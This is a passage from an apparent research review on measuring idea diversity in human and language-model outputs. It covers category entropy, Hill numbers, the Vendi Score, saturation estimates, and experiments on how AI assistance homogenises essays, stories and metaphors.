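The scores of 14% are well below the 50% that guessing would give. Plain embeddings of the idea text did even worse on those two types, at 5% and 3%. Yang and colleagues suggest that whole-idea embeddings often miss a difference in one part when the overall approach is similar. But an embedding that missed the difference would score about 50%, and a score of 5% means the wrong variant was chosen almost every time.

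The prompt for writing variants probably explains this. For each controlled feature, it required the model to use very different words from the source in the variant that kept the feature, and similar words in the variant that changed it. Embeddings did fairly well when the intended answer was the variant worded like the source, and badly when it was the other one. In the only type where both variants were supposed to be worded like the source, embeddings got 35 of 36 right and StructSim got 33.

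The experiment therefore shows that StructSim can resist misleading wording, which is useful because people describe one idea in many ways. It doesn't show how often embeddings fail on ideas that weren't written to be misleading, so 56.2% is a poor estimate of their accuracy on an ordinary pool. None of the six types is designed to set a shared core mechanism against both a shared implementation and a shared supporting part, the combination that reversed the canteen scores.

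StructSim did worst when the variants differed only in implementation, largely because it had clustered all three ideas' implementations together. The researchers also chose the weights, which they describe as a matter of emphasis and not a universal optimum. The study covered only four problems, with three raters per problem, so it gives little guidance on whether the same weights would suit policy proposals or scientific hypotheses.

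An appendix compares StructSim with an LLM judge, GPT-5.5, which rated the novelty of the ideas that the two methods had chosen, once with a plain prompt and once with instructions to focus on purpose and core mechanism. The engineers gave the judge's top ten ideas per problem an average rating of 2.86 with the plain prompt and 2.94 with the structural one, compared with 3.21 for StructSim's ten. Neither difference was statistically significant ($p=0.14$ and $0.24$), so the test does not establish that StructSim is better than a well-prompted judge.

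When the judge chose from all 60 candidates with the structural prompt, it picked only 10 of StructSim's 40 choices, compared with about seven expected by chance. But the paper reports no expert ratings for the judge's selection, so we can't tell which selection was better. The triple test did not include the judge, which would have been a more informative comparison than embeddings.

### Coarse categories and fine ones

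The number of categories affects how diverse a pool of ideas appears. A single category makes every pool uniform, while a separate category for each idea makes every pool as varied as possible. Between these extremes, the choice still has a large effect. Deng and colleagues collected 990 ideas from people and 990 from unprompted sessions with GPT-4o. The people's ideas covered 28 categories, 22% more than the model's 23. Using the same ideas and labels, but counting each combination of context, need and form, gave 208 for people and 89 for the model, more than twice as many.

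The first count probably understates the difference, because people had used all 28 categories and could not have scored higher. The second count has 810 possible combinations, which leaves room for higher scores, but labelling mistakes affect it more. When Gemini 2.5 Flash repeated the labelling, it agreed with GPT-4o on 77% of labels. If the disagreements were independent, the two models would give the same three-part combination to only about 45% of ideas. Such mistakes can inflate the count, since a hundred copies of one idea would fill several combinations if a few were mislabelled.

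*TaxoBench* (2026), a test of how well AI systems organise research papers, found that models tend to make categories too fine when they choose their own. On 15 surveys, GPT-5's groupings scored 13% for agreement with the experts' on the adjusted Rand index, which measures how far two groupings put the same pairs of papers together, corrected for chance. Telling the model to use exactly as many categories as the experts raised the score only to 21%, so most of the disagreement was about which papers belonged together.

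Models also created more categories when they had more information about each paper. This could distort comparisons between human and AI-generated ideas, because a model's detailed paragraph might get its own category while a person's one-line version of the same idea joins a broader one. Shortening every idea to the same level of detail before labelling reduces this risk.

Researchers should choose the level of detail before seeing which pool scores higher, and preferably report results at two levels. The same applies to labels for method families in automated safety research.

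### Checking the labels

A useful first check is to have someone who did not design the categories relabel a new sample of human and AI-written ideas, without seeing the model's labels or knowing who wrote each idea. Chen and colleagues report high agreement between their model and two of the authors, with an average kappa of 0.84 for the type of gap and 0.81 for the type of method. But they measured it on the same 150 papers they had used to refine the categories. They also describe the check as an audit of the model's output, so the two authors may have seen its labels first. Since all 150 were published papers, the check did not test how accurately the model labels AI-written proposals.

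A second labeller should come from another model family, in case a model labels ideas in its own style differently. Chen's team used GPT-5.4-mini as both the labeller and one of the models compared. Zhong and colleagues avoided this by choosing a judge from outside the families they tested. Wen and colleagues' judge, GPT-5.5, generated none of the ideas, but two of their five generators were also OpenAI models.

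Deng's team tried five pairings of generator and labeller. The ranking of their experimental conditions by number of category combinations hardly changed, with an average rank correlation of 0.96, but the size of the gap between people and the unprompted model varied more. With GPT-4o as the labeller, two human ideas differed on average on 0.38 more of the three dimensions than two GPT-4o ideas did, and this rose to 0.57 with Gemini.

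Two labellers who follow the same definitions can agree perfectly and still miss a flaw in the definitions. To find such a flaw, someone else has to build a second taxonomy from the same pool without seeing the first. The two taxonomies should then be compared idea by idea, because they can have the same number of groups but sort the ideas differently. For example, sorting the canteen suggestions by mechanism gives three groups, and so does sorting them by when they take effect (before cooking, when diners return their trays, or at the end of the day). But suggestion 3, which sends tray leftovers to a food bank, is grouped with the evening run to the shelter in the first taxonomy and with the two charges in the second.

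## Collecting comparable pools and scoring them

Once every idea has a label, or every pair of ideas has a similarity score, a formula can summarize the pool's diversity as one number. That number also depends on the collection method. Two pools from the same model can look as if they came from different models if one comes from long lists and the other from separate conversations.

### Long lists and fresh sessions

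Terwiesch, Meincke and colleagues (2026), in *AI and Its Impact on Creativity and Diversity*, asked GPT-4o for products costing under $50 that college students might buy. The model wrote 20 lists of 100 ideas, and 100 ideas drawn at random from those lists had a mean pairwise distance of 0.679. By that result, GPT-4o was clearly more varied than the original GPT-4, which scored 0.585. But when the team collected each idea in a new session, GPT-4o's distance fell to 0.452, the lowest of all the models and strategies in the main comparisons.

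A model that gives only one idea tends to give its most probable one. When it writes a list, its earlier ideas are in its context and it has to produce different ones, so by the fiftieth item it is proposing ideas it would rarely give first. Avoiding repeats within a list can't explain much of the difference, because only about 5% of the pairs in the random 100 came from the same list.

The choice between lists and fresh sessions also affects the comparison with people. The human ideas scored 0.773 and came from many students, who contributed one or a few each. The gap between people and GPT-4o is 0.09 with the lists and 0.32 with the fresh sessions. Fresh sessions are closer to the students' procedure, but students also differ in what they know, while every session of a model starts from the same knowledge.

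Both designs are useful. A manager who asks for 100 ideas at once should care about within-session diversity, the variety among ideas from one person or model run. A teacher whose 100 students each ask for one idea should care about between-session diversity, the variety across separate people or runs.

Diversity within a set of ideas and diversity across sets can move in opposite directions. In *Tracing the Influence of Retrieved Literature on Scientific Ideation in LLMs*, Wang, Dutta Chowdhury and colleagues (2026) gave models sets of eight papers and had them write five research ideas from each set. Ideas from the same set were 5.6% to 17.9% less diverse than ideas written without any papers, depending on how the papers were chosen. But when the researchers pooled ideas from different sets, four of the five ways of choosing papers raised diversity by 10.2% to 18.1%. Measuring only one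 kind of diversity would have missed the opposite effect on the other.

The pooled figure conceals the other one almost completely. If a pool combines $m$ groups of $k$ ideas, the share of its pairs that come from the same group is

$$\frac{k-1}{mk-1}.$$

With ten sets of five ideas, that is 4/49, or 8%. Studies should therefore report the two figures separately.

### What else has to match

Pools should contain equal numbers of ideas. *Measuring Data Diversity with Embeddings* (Su, Wegmann and colleagues, 2026) points out that several scores are sums over ideas or pairs, so they grow with the pool even if the ideas are no more varied. Enlarging a pool also can add categories but never remove them. If one pool is larger, a researcher can draw many random samples from it, each the size of the smaller pool, and average their scores.

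The instructions should match too. If students are asked for their five best ideas while a model is told to be as varied as possible, the difference in their scores will partly reflect the difference in instructions. When Terwiesch and colleagues had a language model rephrase 200 human and 200 GPT-4 product ideas, 80% to 90% of the diversity gap remained, so writing style explained only a small part of it.

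Any report of a result should also include the settings and the exact model version. Raising GPT-4o's temperature from 0 to 1 increased its diversity from 0.618 to 0.679, about a quarter of the difference between lists and fresh sessions. GPT-4 Turbo scored 0.756, while the GPT-4 released a year earlier scored 0.585, so naming only "GPT-4" in a paper is not specific enough.

### Scores for labelled ideas

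If a share $p_i$ of the pool belongs to category $i$, the category entropy in bits is

$$H=-\sum_i p_i\log_2 p_i.$$

Grouped by mechanism, the canteen pool has three categories, each with a third of the ideas, so its entropy is $H=\log_2 3$, or about 1.58 bits. The effective number, $2^H$, converts this to a count of equally common categories, here 3. Evenness, $H/\log_2 k$, is the entropy divided by its maximum for the $k$ categories present, here 1.

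The pool of 98 fines, one booking scheme and one donation scheme also has three mechanisms, but its entropy is 0.16 bits, its effective number 1.12 and its evenness 0.10. Evenness can mislead if reported alone. A pool with 50 fines and 50 booking schemes has an evenness of 1. Replacing one booking scheme with a donation scheme adds a mechanism, yet evenness drops to 0.68, while the effective number rises from 2 to 2.1.

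Effective numbers also make percentage changes meaningful. Suppose someone adds six ideas to the canteen pool, two for each of three new mechanisms. The effective number doubles to 6, but the entropy rises by only 63%, to 2.58 bits. *Entropy and Diversity* (2020) lists this doubling, called the replication principle, among its conditions for diversity measures.

Ecologists use a whole family of effective numbers, called Hill numbers:

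$$D_q=\left(\sum_i p_i^{\,q}\right)^{1/(1-q)}.$$

At $q=0$ this counts the categories. As $q$ approaches 1 it becomes $2^H$, and at $q=2$ it mostly reflects the most common categories. Comparing scores at several values of $q$ can distinguish pools that an average cannot. A pool split evenly between two ideas scores 2 at every $q$. A pool of 100 with 71 copies of one idea and 29 ideas that each appear once scores 30, 4.9 and 2.0 at $q=0$, 1 and 2. The score falls because the rare ideas count for less as $q$ increases.

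All these scores treat every pair of categories as equally different, so three ways of charging diners count as much as three unrelated mechanisms if each has its own label.

### Scores for pairwise distances

Mean pairwise distance needs no labels, but one outlier can raise it considerably. If ten ideas are all 0.2 apart, moving one of them to a distance of 0.9 from the rest raises the mean from 0.2 to 0.34, although the other nine are as repetitive as before.

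A pool with duplicates can even have a higher mean distance than one without. In *Measuring Diversity* (2024), Mironov and Prokhorenkova compare two ways of placing 16 points in a square. Four identical points in each corner have a mean distance of 0.91, while 16 different points spread across the whole square average only 0.71. By this score, four extreme proposals repeated four times each would be more diverse than 16 different ones.

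The mean pairwise distance also becomes less sensitive as variety grows. *The Vendi Score* (Friedman and Dieng, 2022) illustrates this weakness with coloured shapes. In a large pool with $k$ equally common and completely different ideas, the mean is about $1-1/k$. Going from two ideas to four raises it from 0.50 to 0.75, but going from 10 to 20 raises it only from 0.90 to 0.95.

A simpler score is the share of non-duplicates, $U/N$, where $U$ is the number of ideas that are not too similar to any earlier one and $N$ is the total. Meincke, Mollick and Terwiesch (2024), in *Prompting Diverse Ideas*, set the cut-off at a cosine similarity of 0.8, so two clothing repair kits with a similarity of 0.82 counted as the same idea. The cut-off is hard to choose, the share falls as a pool grows, and it ignores how the repeats are distributed. A pool of 100 scores 50% whether it contains 50 ideas that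 each appear twice or one idea that appears 51 times and 49 that appear once.

The mean nearest-neighbour distance averages each idea's distance to the idea most like it. With $d_{ij}$ as the distance between ideas $i$ and $j$, it is

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_i\min_{j\neq i}d_{ij}.$$

This measure detects near-copies well, but it drops to zero if every idea has an exact duplicate. The canteen pool would score 0 by mechanism, and so would a pool of 50 different mechanisms with two ideas each.

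### The Vendi Score

Friedman and Dieng designed the Vendi Score to give an effective number without labels. It starts with a table $K$ of the similarities between all $n$ ideas, with 1 for each idea compared with itself. The eigenvalues of $K/n$, written $\lambda_i$, are numbers that summarize how the similarities overlap. For a suitable similarity measure (technically, one that makes $K$ positive semidefinite), they are never negative and add up to 1, so they can replace category shares in the entropy formula:

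$$\text{VS}=\exp\left(-\sum_i\lambda_i\ln\lambda_i\right).$$

For two ideas with similarity $s$, the eigenvalues are $(1+s)/2$ and $(1-s)/2$. Completely different ideas ($s=0$) have equal eigenvalues and a score of 2. As $s$ rises, one eigenvalue grows and the other shrinks, and the score falls to 1 for identical ideas ($s=1$). More generally, a pool with a Vendi Score of $v$ is as diverse as $v$ completely dissimilar items, according to *Applications of the Vendi score in genomic epidemiology* (2025). *Cousins Of The Vendi Score* (2023) extends the method to the other Hill numbers.

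In the canteen pool, suppose the only similarity is the word overlap of 0.47 between suggestions 1 and 3. The eigenvalues are then 1.47/6, 0.53/6 and four of 1/6, and the score is about 5.8. If similarity is instead scored as 1 when two suggestions share a mechanism and 0 when they don't, three eigenvalues are 1/3, the other three are 0, and the score is exactly 3.

| Score for the canteen pool | By mechanism | By wording (only the 0.47 overlap) |
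|---|---|---|
| Mean pairwise distance | 0.80 | 0.97 |
| Non-duplicates, cut-off 0.4 | 3 of 6 | 5 of 6 |
| Non-duplicates, cut-off 0.5 | 3 of 6 | 6 of 6 |
| Mean nearest-neighbour distance | 0 | 0.84 |
| Vendi Score | 3.0 | 5.8 |

The same formula scores the six suggestions as three ideas or as nearly six, depending only on the definition of similarity. A more sophisticated formula can't make up for a poor definition.

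With embeddings, the Vendi Score usually undercounts different ideas. Schaeffer and colleagues found that two different ideas for the same prompt typically have a cosine similarity of about 0.7. If every pair in a pool of different ideas scored 0.7, the Vendi Score would be only 7.2 for 100 ideas and about 15 for 1,000. These scores are comparable only between pools of the same size that answer the same question and are embedded with the same encoder, and they are not literal counts of ideas.

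Mironov and Prokhorenkova show that the Vendi Score can fall when items move farther apart. In their example with three points on a circle, moving one point away from the other two lowers the score from 1.941 to 1.916. This example requires a negative cosine similarity, which Terwiesch and colleagues say rarely occurs between ideas, so it may matter little for text. Still, Mironov and Prokhorenkova found that none of the existing measures they examined met all three of their conditions: diversity should rise when distances rise, a duplicate should add less diversity than any new item, and small changes in distance should not cause jumps in the score. They constructed two measures that meet all three, but both take too long to compute for practical use.

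### Comparing the scores on known pools

Su and colleagues tested 21 embedding-based scores on pools of 10,000 Wikipedia sentences. They varied how many topics a pool covered, how evenly the sentences were spread over them, and how unrelated the topics were, then checked whether each score ranked the pools correctly. Graph Entropy, which adds up the entropy of each text's distances to the others, had the highest average rank correlation, at 0.88, compared with 0.77 for the Vendi Score. Mean pairwise distance did worse than both on all three kinds of variation, and the team advises against using it.

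That advice is sound for most purposes, but the ranking of the alternatives is less certain. Mean pairwise distance performed reasonably on the number and evenness of topics with another encoder, Qwen3. Graph Entropy is also hard to interpret. In the mixed-source test that accompanied Su and colleagues' software, adding scientific abstracts to a pool of news lowered it slightly, from 6,898.4 to 6,897.5, and adding two more sources raised it only to 6,902.2. The Vendi Score rose from 90 to 203 over the same steps. The Vendi Score is easier to use for finding out how much two pools differ in diversity, and not only which is more diverse.

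Neither test used ideas that all answer the same question. A researcher with 100 proposals on one problem would do better to label them by mechanism and report both the number and the effective number of categories, with an embedding score as a check.

### Uncertainty when ideas share a session

Another round of collection would give a somewhat different score, and the uncertainty depends mainly on the number of sessions, because ideas in the same list influence each other. An early theme can constrain later ideas, which psychologists call fixation. If ideas from the same list have a correlation of 0.05 in whether they charge diners, 1,000 ideas from ten lists estimate the share that charge diners about as precisely as 168 independent ideas would. A single list of 100 ideas gives no information about how much lists vary.

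Bootstrapping over sessions accounts for this. A program draws $m$ sessions at random, with replacement, from the $m$ collected, keeping each session's ideas together, and calculates the score. It repeats this perhaps 1,000 times, and the middle 95% of the scores form the interval. Terwiesch and colleagues treated each idea as a separate observation, so their intervals of about ±0.009 are probably too narrow, though the difference between 0.679 and 0.452 is so large that it would surely still be statistically significant with wider ones.

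Diversity scores need a modified bootstrap because drawing a session twice adds artificial duplicates. *One Tool, One Taste?* (2026), a study of websites that people built with AI, avoids the standard version, since a bootstrap sample of its 73 sites would contain only about 46 different ones. It reports an order-2 Vendi Score (based on the Hill number with $q=2$) of 12.0, with two intervals. A jackknife, which leaves out one site at a time and scales up the resulting variation, gives 9.1 to 15.0. Repeatedly scoring 66 of the 73 sites gives 11.0 to 12.8. The second interval is narrower mainly because any two samples of 66 share most of their sites, so the jackknife is the safer guide. When several ideas come from the same session, the jackknife should leave out a whole session at a time. For mean pairwise distance, the bootstrap also works if it skips pairs made up of a session and its own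 copy.

### Estimating how many ideas remain

Repeats are also evidence of how many ideas a group or a model has left. Kornish and Ulrich (2011), in *Opportunity Spaces in Innovation*, borrowed a method that ecologists use to count fish: catch some, return them to the lake and see how often the same ones come up again. If there are $T$ equally likely ideas, the expected number of different ones among $n$ is

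$$u(n)=T\left(1-e^{-n/T}\right).$$

This is a saturation curve, which rises steeply while almost every idea is new and flattens as repeats become more common. Given $n$ and $u$, a program can solve the equation for $T$.

In one of Kornish and Ulrich's five datasets, 58 students proposed 290 products for much the same brief that GPT-4o later received. Each rater read about 80 ideas and marked those that were essentially identical. Two ideas counted as the same if at least 70% of the raters who saw both had matched them, which left 271 different ideas. The equation gives a $T$ of about 2,100, with a 95% interval from 1,333 to 3,333.

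The estimate depends heavily on the definition of sameness. If two ideas count as the same when at least half the raters match them, 252 different ideas remain and $T$ falls to about 1,000. Kornish and Ulrich also grouped the ideas by shared need, which gave 147 groups out of an estimated 225, and by broad category, which gave 88 out of an estimated 103. The students had found most of the categories but only a small share of the individual products. Asking them for more ideas would mostly have produced new variants within categories they had already found.

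Assuming that all ideas are equally likely did little harm in these datasets, but it is much riskier for language models. If a model gives one idea 90% of the time and otherwise picks evenly among 1,000 others, 100 fresh sessions would produce about 11 different ideas. The estimated total from the equation would also be only 11, rather than 1,001.

Long conversations cause the opposite error. Meincke and colleagues had GPT-4 generate about 1,200 ideas at a time with all its earlier ideas in context. They estimated that it could produce about 3,700 different ideas, or 4,700 if it first drafted short ideas and then made them bolder and more different. Both figures exceed the students' 2,100, but the equation assumes independent draws, and a model with its earlier ideas in context can avoid repeating them. Kornish and Ulrich's students could also avoid repeating themselves, but this barely affected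 the estimate because each gave only about five ideas. The GPT-4 study also used a cosine cut-off instead of raters, so its totals are useful for comparing prompts but not for comparing GPT-4 with people.

### Finding what the whole pool lacks

Every score so far takes only the pool's ideas as input, so none can detect an omission like the quality of the canteen's food. The effective number of the six suggestions would be 3 whether there were three possible mechanisms or 30. StructSim's coverage score has the same limit, since it builds its list of concepts from the ideas it receives. A saturation curve has it too, because the curve flattens when one group or model runs out of ideas, even if others would have many more. Kornish and Ulrich make a similar point about surgical instruments, for which schoolchildren, engineers and surgeons would each produce a different set of ideas.

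An outside reference can reveal such gaps, and one option is a set of human ideas $R$. For each reference idea $r$, a program finds the closest idea $x$ in the pool $P$ and averages the distances:

$$C=\frac{1}{|R|}\sum_{r\in R}\min_{x\in P}d(r,x).$$

A lower value means better coverage. Terwiesch and colleagues applied this measure to 200 human product ideas and a growing pool from GPT-4o. As the pool grew from 100 ideas to 1,000, the average distance from a human idea to its closest match fell from 0.546 to 0.478, and the largest distance fell from 0.762 to 0.711. The team stresses that coverage kept improving without levelling off, though some improvement is inevitable because adding ideas can never move the closest one further away. With 1,000 ideas, the average cosine similarity between a human idea and its closest match was still only 0.52, well below the 0.8 that Meincke and colleagues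 had used to identify duplicates. Running the same calculation on ideas from two separate groups of people would give a fair standard for how close the matches should be.

An average distance does not identify which ideas are missing, so someone should read the reference ideas with the most distant matches. Reversing the calculation is also worthwhile, to find model ideas that no person proposed.

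The other option is a taxonomy built from the literature. Suppose studies of canteen waste identify five causes: diners take too much, the kitchen cooks too much, the food is unappealing, portions are too big and lunch breaks are too short. The six suggestions address only the first two, so they cover 40% of the list, and the other three are where to look for more ideas. The score is only as good as the list, since published research can omit a cause as easily as a model can. Ideas that fit no category need separate reading, because they may be irrelevant or may contain a framing that the literature has missed.

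## What experiments on AI-assisted writing show

Essays and stories are harder to compare than one-sentence suggestions because each contains many ideas and has its own style. Most researchers who study AI-assisted writing have therefore scored vocabulary, embeddings or stylistic features, and few have labelled the ideas. In some experiments the AI proposed ideas before anyone wrote, in others it continued a writer's sentences, and in others it edited a finished text.

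### Richer vocabulary in admissions essays

Applicants to American universities submit a personal statement, an essay about themselves that they are supposed to write without AI. *Impersonal Statements* compared essays by 83,160 applicants from before and after ChatGPT's release in November 2022. The team then extended the work to over 160,000 essays in *LLM-Era College Admissions Essays Exhibit Paradoxical Semantic Trends*, and a later version of that paper covered 372,793 applicants at four universities. The newest account is *The Creative Link Between Words and Ideas is Weakening*, by Moon, Kushlev and colleagues.

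After ChatGPT's release, the words in applicants' essays became more varied, but the sentences within each essay became more alike, and so did the essays themselves. These shifts were largest among applicants from minority groups. The abstracts give the direction of the changes but not their size, and with this many applicants, even a tiny change would be statistically significant.

These comparisons are natural experiments, in which researchers compare what people did before and after an outside event. The team checked that the shifts did not continue earlier trends or result from the pandemic. Other events could still have contributed. For example, in June 2023 the US Supreme Court ended race-conscious admissions but allowed applicants to write about how race had affected their lives, which may have changed what minority applicants discussed.

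Three controlled experiments avoid this problem. According to an opinion article in the Greek newspaper To Vima, students uploaded admissions essays from before 2022 and had AI either revise them or write new ones. Both kinds of AI essay used more varied words than the originals, but their ideas were less varied and they were less distinct from other essays. The revised essays were more distinct than the new ones.

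It is less clear that the scores for sentences and essays measure ideas. Repeated words alone cannot explain the greater similarity within essays, because the words became more varied while the sentences became more alike. But good editing can also make an essay's sentences more alike. If a statement wanders from a chess club to a grandmother's illness to a love of physics, an editor who kept only the part about the illness would lower its diversity score.

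When essays are compared with each other, a shared style can make them look less distinct. If a model adds "profound", "resilience" and "tapestry" to every essay, each essay gains vocabulary but also shares more words with the rest. Scores for whole documents usually come from embeddings, as they do in the same group's later work, and a shared style can affect those scores too.

This matters most in the revision experiment. If a student asks AI to revise an essay about repairing a bicycle, the topic presumably stays the same. If the essay becomes less distinct from other essays, the model may have changed the ideas, for example by replacing the student's ending with a lesson about perseverance that it adds to many essays, or it may only have smoothed the prose. An embedding score could fall by the same amount in both cases.

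### Why readers rate the newer essays as more creative

Raters judged the post-ChatGPT essays to be more creative, even though their ideas scored as less varied. Using mediation analysis, which divides an overall effect into parts that pass through different intermediate variables, the team found that wider vocabulary raised the ratings by more than the convergence of ideas lowered them. This remained true even when human and AI raters considered many essays together. Mediation analysis can attribute an effect to the wrong variable, though. ChatGPT also fixes grammar and smooths transitions, and raters may have been rewarding those changes rather than the vocabulary.

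In human writing, varied words tend to go with varied ideas. Moon, Kushlev and colleagues found that this association weakened or reversed in text from language models. Varied wording is therefore a reasonable sign of varied ideas in human essays but a poor one in AI essays.

In *Good human thinking populates AI's semantic blind spots*, Moon, Johnson and colleagues (2026) similarly found that creativity scores were barely related to unusual content in AI-written essays. They measured how much each text expands the range of a pool by averaging two standardized scores: how isolated the text is from dense clusters of other texts, and how poorly it fits any single cluster. They used samples from 1,600 admissions essays by people and 1,000 by GPT-5-mini. An increase of one standard deviation in expansion was associated with an automatic creativity score 0.67 standard deviations higher among the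 human essays, but only 0.05 higher among the AI essays.

The human essays that differed most from the model's had higher creativity ratings, and their writers had slightly higher SAT scores and college grades. The last two associations are very small (0.10 and 0.05 in standardized units), but they are some evidence that AI leaves out valuable ideas. Style may again explain some of the distance between human and AI essays.

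In an earlier study by some of the same researchers, *Homogenizing effect of large language models (LLMs) on creative diversity*, Moon, Green and Kushlev analysed 2,200 admissions essays and found that each additional human essay contributed more new ideas than each additional GPT-4 essay. GPT-4 wrote its essays by itself, so the result doesn't show what happens when people use a model for help.

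AI widens vocabulary in some kinds of writing but not others. *An LLM-Associated Register Shift in Korean Journal Abstracts* (2026) reports that abstracts of 600 to 800 characters averaged 98.0 distinct dictionary forms in 2026, up from 89.1 in 2022. For online course essays, however, *How Large Language Models Are Changing MOOC Essay Answers* (2025) reports that the type-token ratio fell from 0.617 before ChatGPT to 0.577 at least a year afterwards, although longer answers could account for some of the fall.

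In *AI Suggestions Homogenize Writing Toward Western Styles and Diminish Cultural Nuances* (2024), a model's suggestions raised the type-token ratio of Indian writers' essays but not of American writers' essays, which eliminated the difference between the two groups. The Indian writers' vocabulary became richer and, by this measure, more like the Americans'. A vocabulary score can rise, fall or stay the same as people use more AI, so it is weak evidence about their ideas.

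### When the model supplies sentences or plots

Padmakumar and He collected 300 argumentative essays from 38 experienced writers. In each session, a writer wrote three essays on different topics: one alone, one with the base model GPT-3 and one with InstructGPT. Pressing a key brought up five possible continuations, which the writer could accept, edit or ignore. Writers had to ask for suggestions at least five times per essay. They accepted one about 70% of the time, and the models supplied roughly a third of the finished text.

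To compare content, the researchers had GPT-3.5 summarize each essay as a list of key points. The average similarity between lists on the same topic was 0.154 for people writing alone, 0.158 with GPT-3 and 0.166 with InstructGPT. Only the increase with InstructGPT, about 8%, was statistically significant, which fits the evidence that post-training narrows a model's output. But with 100 essays per condition, the study could easily miss an effect as small as GPT-3's, so base models may still reduce diversity.

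The writing became more alike because of the text InstructGPT inserted. The parts people wrote themselves did not, so the writers seem to have mixed the model's ideas in with their own without changing how they wrote the rest.

Key points are closer to ideas than full essays are, but Padmakumar and He compared the lists with ROUGE-L, so the scores still depended on wording. "Students should learn to manage money" scores 0.83 against "Students should learn to manage stress" but only 0.17 against "Schools ought to teach personal finance," which makes the same point. Even the loosest cut-off the researchers used to count unique key points, a score of 0.2, would have treated the money and personal finance sentences as different points. At that cut-off, 54% of key points were unique when people wrote alone and 49% when they wrote with InstructGPT.

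A summary can carry over phrases from its essay, and essays written with InstructGPT repeated more phrases. An embedding-based comparison showed the same pattern as ROUGE-L, so repeated exact wording probably doesn't explain all of the convergence. However, neither score can fully distinguish repeated arguments from repeated phrasing.

In *Generative AI enhances individual creativity but reduces the collective diversity of novel content* (Doshi and Hauser, 2024), 293 participants wrote short stories. Some worked without AI, some could get one story idea from a model, and some could get up to five. Access to AI ideas improved the ratings of individual stories but made the stories more similar to each other.

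Doshi and Hauser also used embeddings to measure similarity, but their participants wrote the stories, so the model's prose could affect the result less than in Padmakumar and He's experiment. The similarity is therefore more likely to come from shared plots than from shared style.

The participants had first taken a creativity test in which they named ten words as different from each other as possible. People with lower scores gained more from the AI ideas, but they did not request them more often. In the group with access to five ideas, more and less creative writers both requested all five 24.5% of the time. The larger gain therefore came from what the ideas added to their stories.

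### When the model edits a finished text

Many people ask a model to polish their drafts. *The Shrinking Landscape of Linguistic Diversity* (Sourati, Karimi-Malekabadi and colleagues, 2025; published in Nature Human Behaviour in 2026) studied this use with over 880,000 texts. The researchers first tracked how much texts varied in writing complexity, measured by a combined score. After ChatGPT's release, this variance declined in Reddit stories, local news articles and the abstracts of computer-science preprints. In the abstracts, the decline had begun before the release and became steeper after it. The estimated share of AI-written text helped predict later changes in variance for the stories and abstracts, but not for the news.

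The researchers then had GPT-3.5, Llama 3 70B and Gemini Pro rewrite 1,000 stories and 1,000 abstracts from before ChatGPT, with neutral instructions such as to improve the grammar or clarity. Rewriting reduced the variance in complexity by 21% to 50% across datasets and models. To check whether rewriting preserved the meaning, they compared the embedding of each text with that of its rewrite, and the similarity was above 0.95 for 87% of the pairs.

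Those similarities suggest that the rewrites mostly kept to their subjects, but they don't show that different people's ideas stayed equally far apart, because each rewrite was compared only with its own original. Suppose two texts with nothing in common have the embeddings (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0), and polishing raises the third number, which reflects formality, from 0 to 0.3 in both. Each text then has a similarity of 0.96 to its original, but the similarity between the two rises from 0 to 0.08.

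In this example, one researcher could correctly report that rewriting preserved the content, and another could correctly report that the texts had become more similar. Neither could tell from these numbers whether the ideas had changed. (By construction, they had not.)

Abdulhai, White and colleagues (2026), in *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*, are more doubtful that editing preserves meaning. They gave models essays that people had written in 2021, along with feedback from human experts, and had the models revise them. The models' revisions moved the essays' embeddings further than people's revisions did, and in a common direction rather than various ones, even when the instruction was to correct only the grammar.

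The team interprets this as a change of meaning, and some of it may be. But a shared style would also produce a common movement, as in the formality example. Their experiment with human users gives better evidence about content. Extensive use of a model led to a nearly 70% increase in essays that stayed neutral on the question. An essay that takes no side differs in substance from one that does, whatever its wording. But if participants chose how much to use the model, people with weaker opinions may have relied on it more, which would exaggerate its effect.

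*Does AI Homogenize Student Thinking?* tested whether the instructions matter. GPT-5-mini revised each of 1,375 student essays on car-free cities and the US electoral college under three prompts: one simply asked it to improve the essay, one told it to strengthen the argument and add counterarguments, and one invited it to rewrite the essay in its own way. GPT-5 then scored all the essays on six structural features.

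The variance in cohesion, or how well the parts of an essay connect, fell by 70% to 78%. The variance in perspective plurality, or how many viewpoints an essay considers, increased. The variance in depth of argument fell with less specific instructions but increased with more specific ones.

These scores measure how much of a feature an essay has, not which ideas it contains. If GPT-5-mini added the same objection about disabled drivers to half the essays on car-free cities, the variance in perspective plurality could increase, although the pool would gain at most one idea. The loss of variance in cohesion might only mean that disorganized essays caught up with organized ones. The experiment also left out the students' own choices, since they could not reject an edit or ask for a different one.

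### Supplying ideas compared with explaining them

In *Human diversity fuels collective creativity that large language models cannot simulate or sustain*, Dong and Yakura (2026) compared two uses of AI in one experiment. They asked 644 people, about half of them native English speakers, to invent metaphors for four experiences, such as their most boring class and the messiest room they had lived in. Each answer had two parts: what the experience felt like and why.

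One group worked without AI. A second group (AI ideation) saw five metaphors with explanations from GPT-4o before writing. A third group (AI refinement) invented a metaphor first and then saw five possible explanations for it. Dong and Yakura embedded the metaphors and measured how similar each was to the average embedding of the others in its group.

| Mean similarity of metaphors | No AI | AI ideation | AI refinement |
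|---|---|---|---|
| Native English writers | 0.421 | 0.457 | 0.426 |
| Non-native English writers | 0.398 | 0.451 | 0.409 |

Using AI to generate ideas made the metaphors significantly more similar to one another. When people used AI to refine their ideas instead, the metaphors were statistically indistinguishable in similarity from those written without AI, and the researchers conclude that refinement preserves the diversity of ideas.

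That conclusion is weaker than it sounds, because participants in the refinement group had already invented their metaphors before the AI helped them. In this comparison, the AI could affect the text only indirectly, by translating it for people who worked in another language or by influencing the next metaphor they wrote. The result mainly confirms that metaphors stay varied when people invent their own and then use AI for something else. To test polishing, the researchers would need to let the AI reword the metaphors.

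When Dong and Yakura embedded the explanations as well, similarity was 0.046 higher with refinement and 0.028 higher with ideation than without AI. The difference between refinement and ideation was not significant. They take this as a sign that refinement leaves ideas diverse but makes their expression more alike.

The explanations may have converged in substance too. Two people could compare a boring class to a delayed flight, one because nobody knew when it would end and the other because everyone had given up complaining. The reason is part of the metaphor, so a model that suggests the first reason to both people removes a difference between their ideas. Someone would have to read the explanations to find out how often this happened.

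The study also found that non-native writers produced more varied metaphors than native writers when nobody used AI. With AI ideation, the gap shrank from 0.024 to 0.006 and was no longer significant. But the change in the gap was not itself significant ($p=0.28$), so the experiment doesn't establish that AI removed the non-native writers' advantage.

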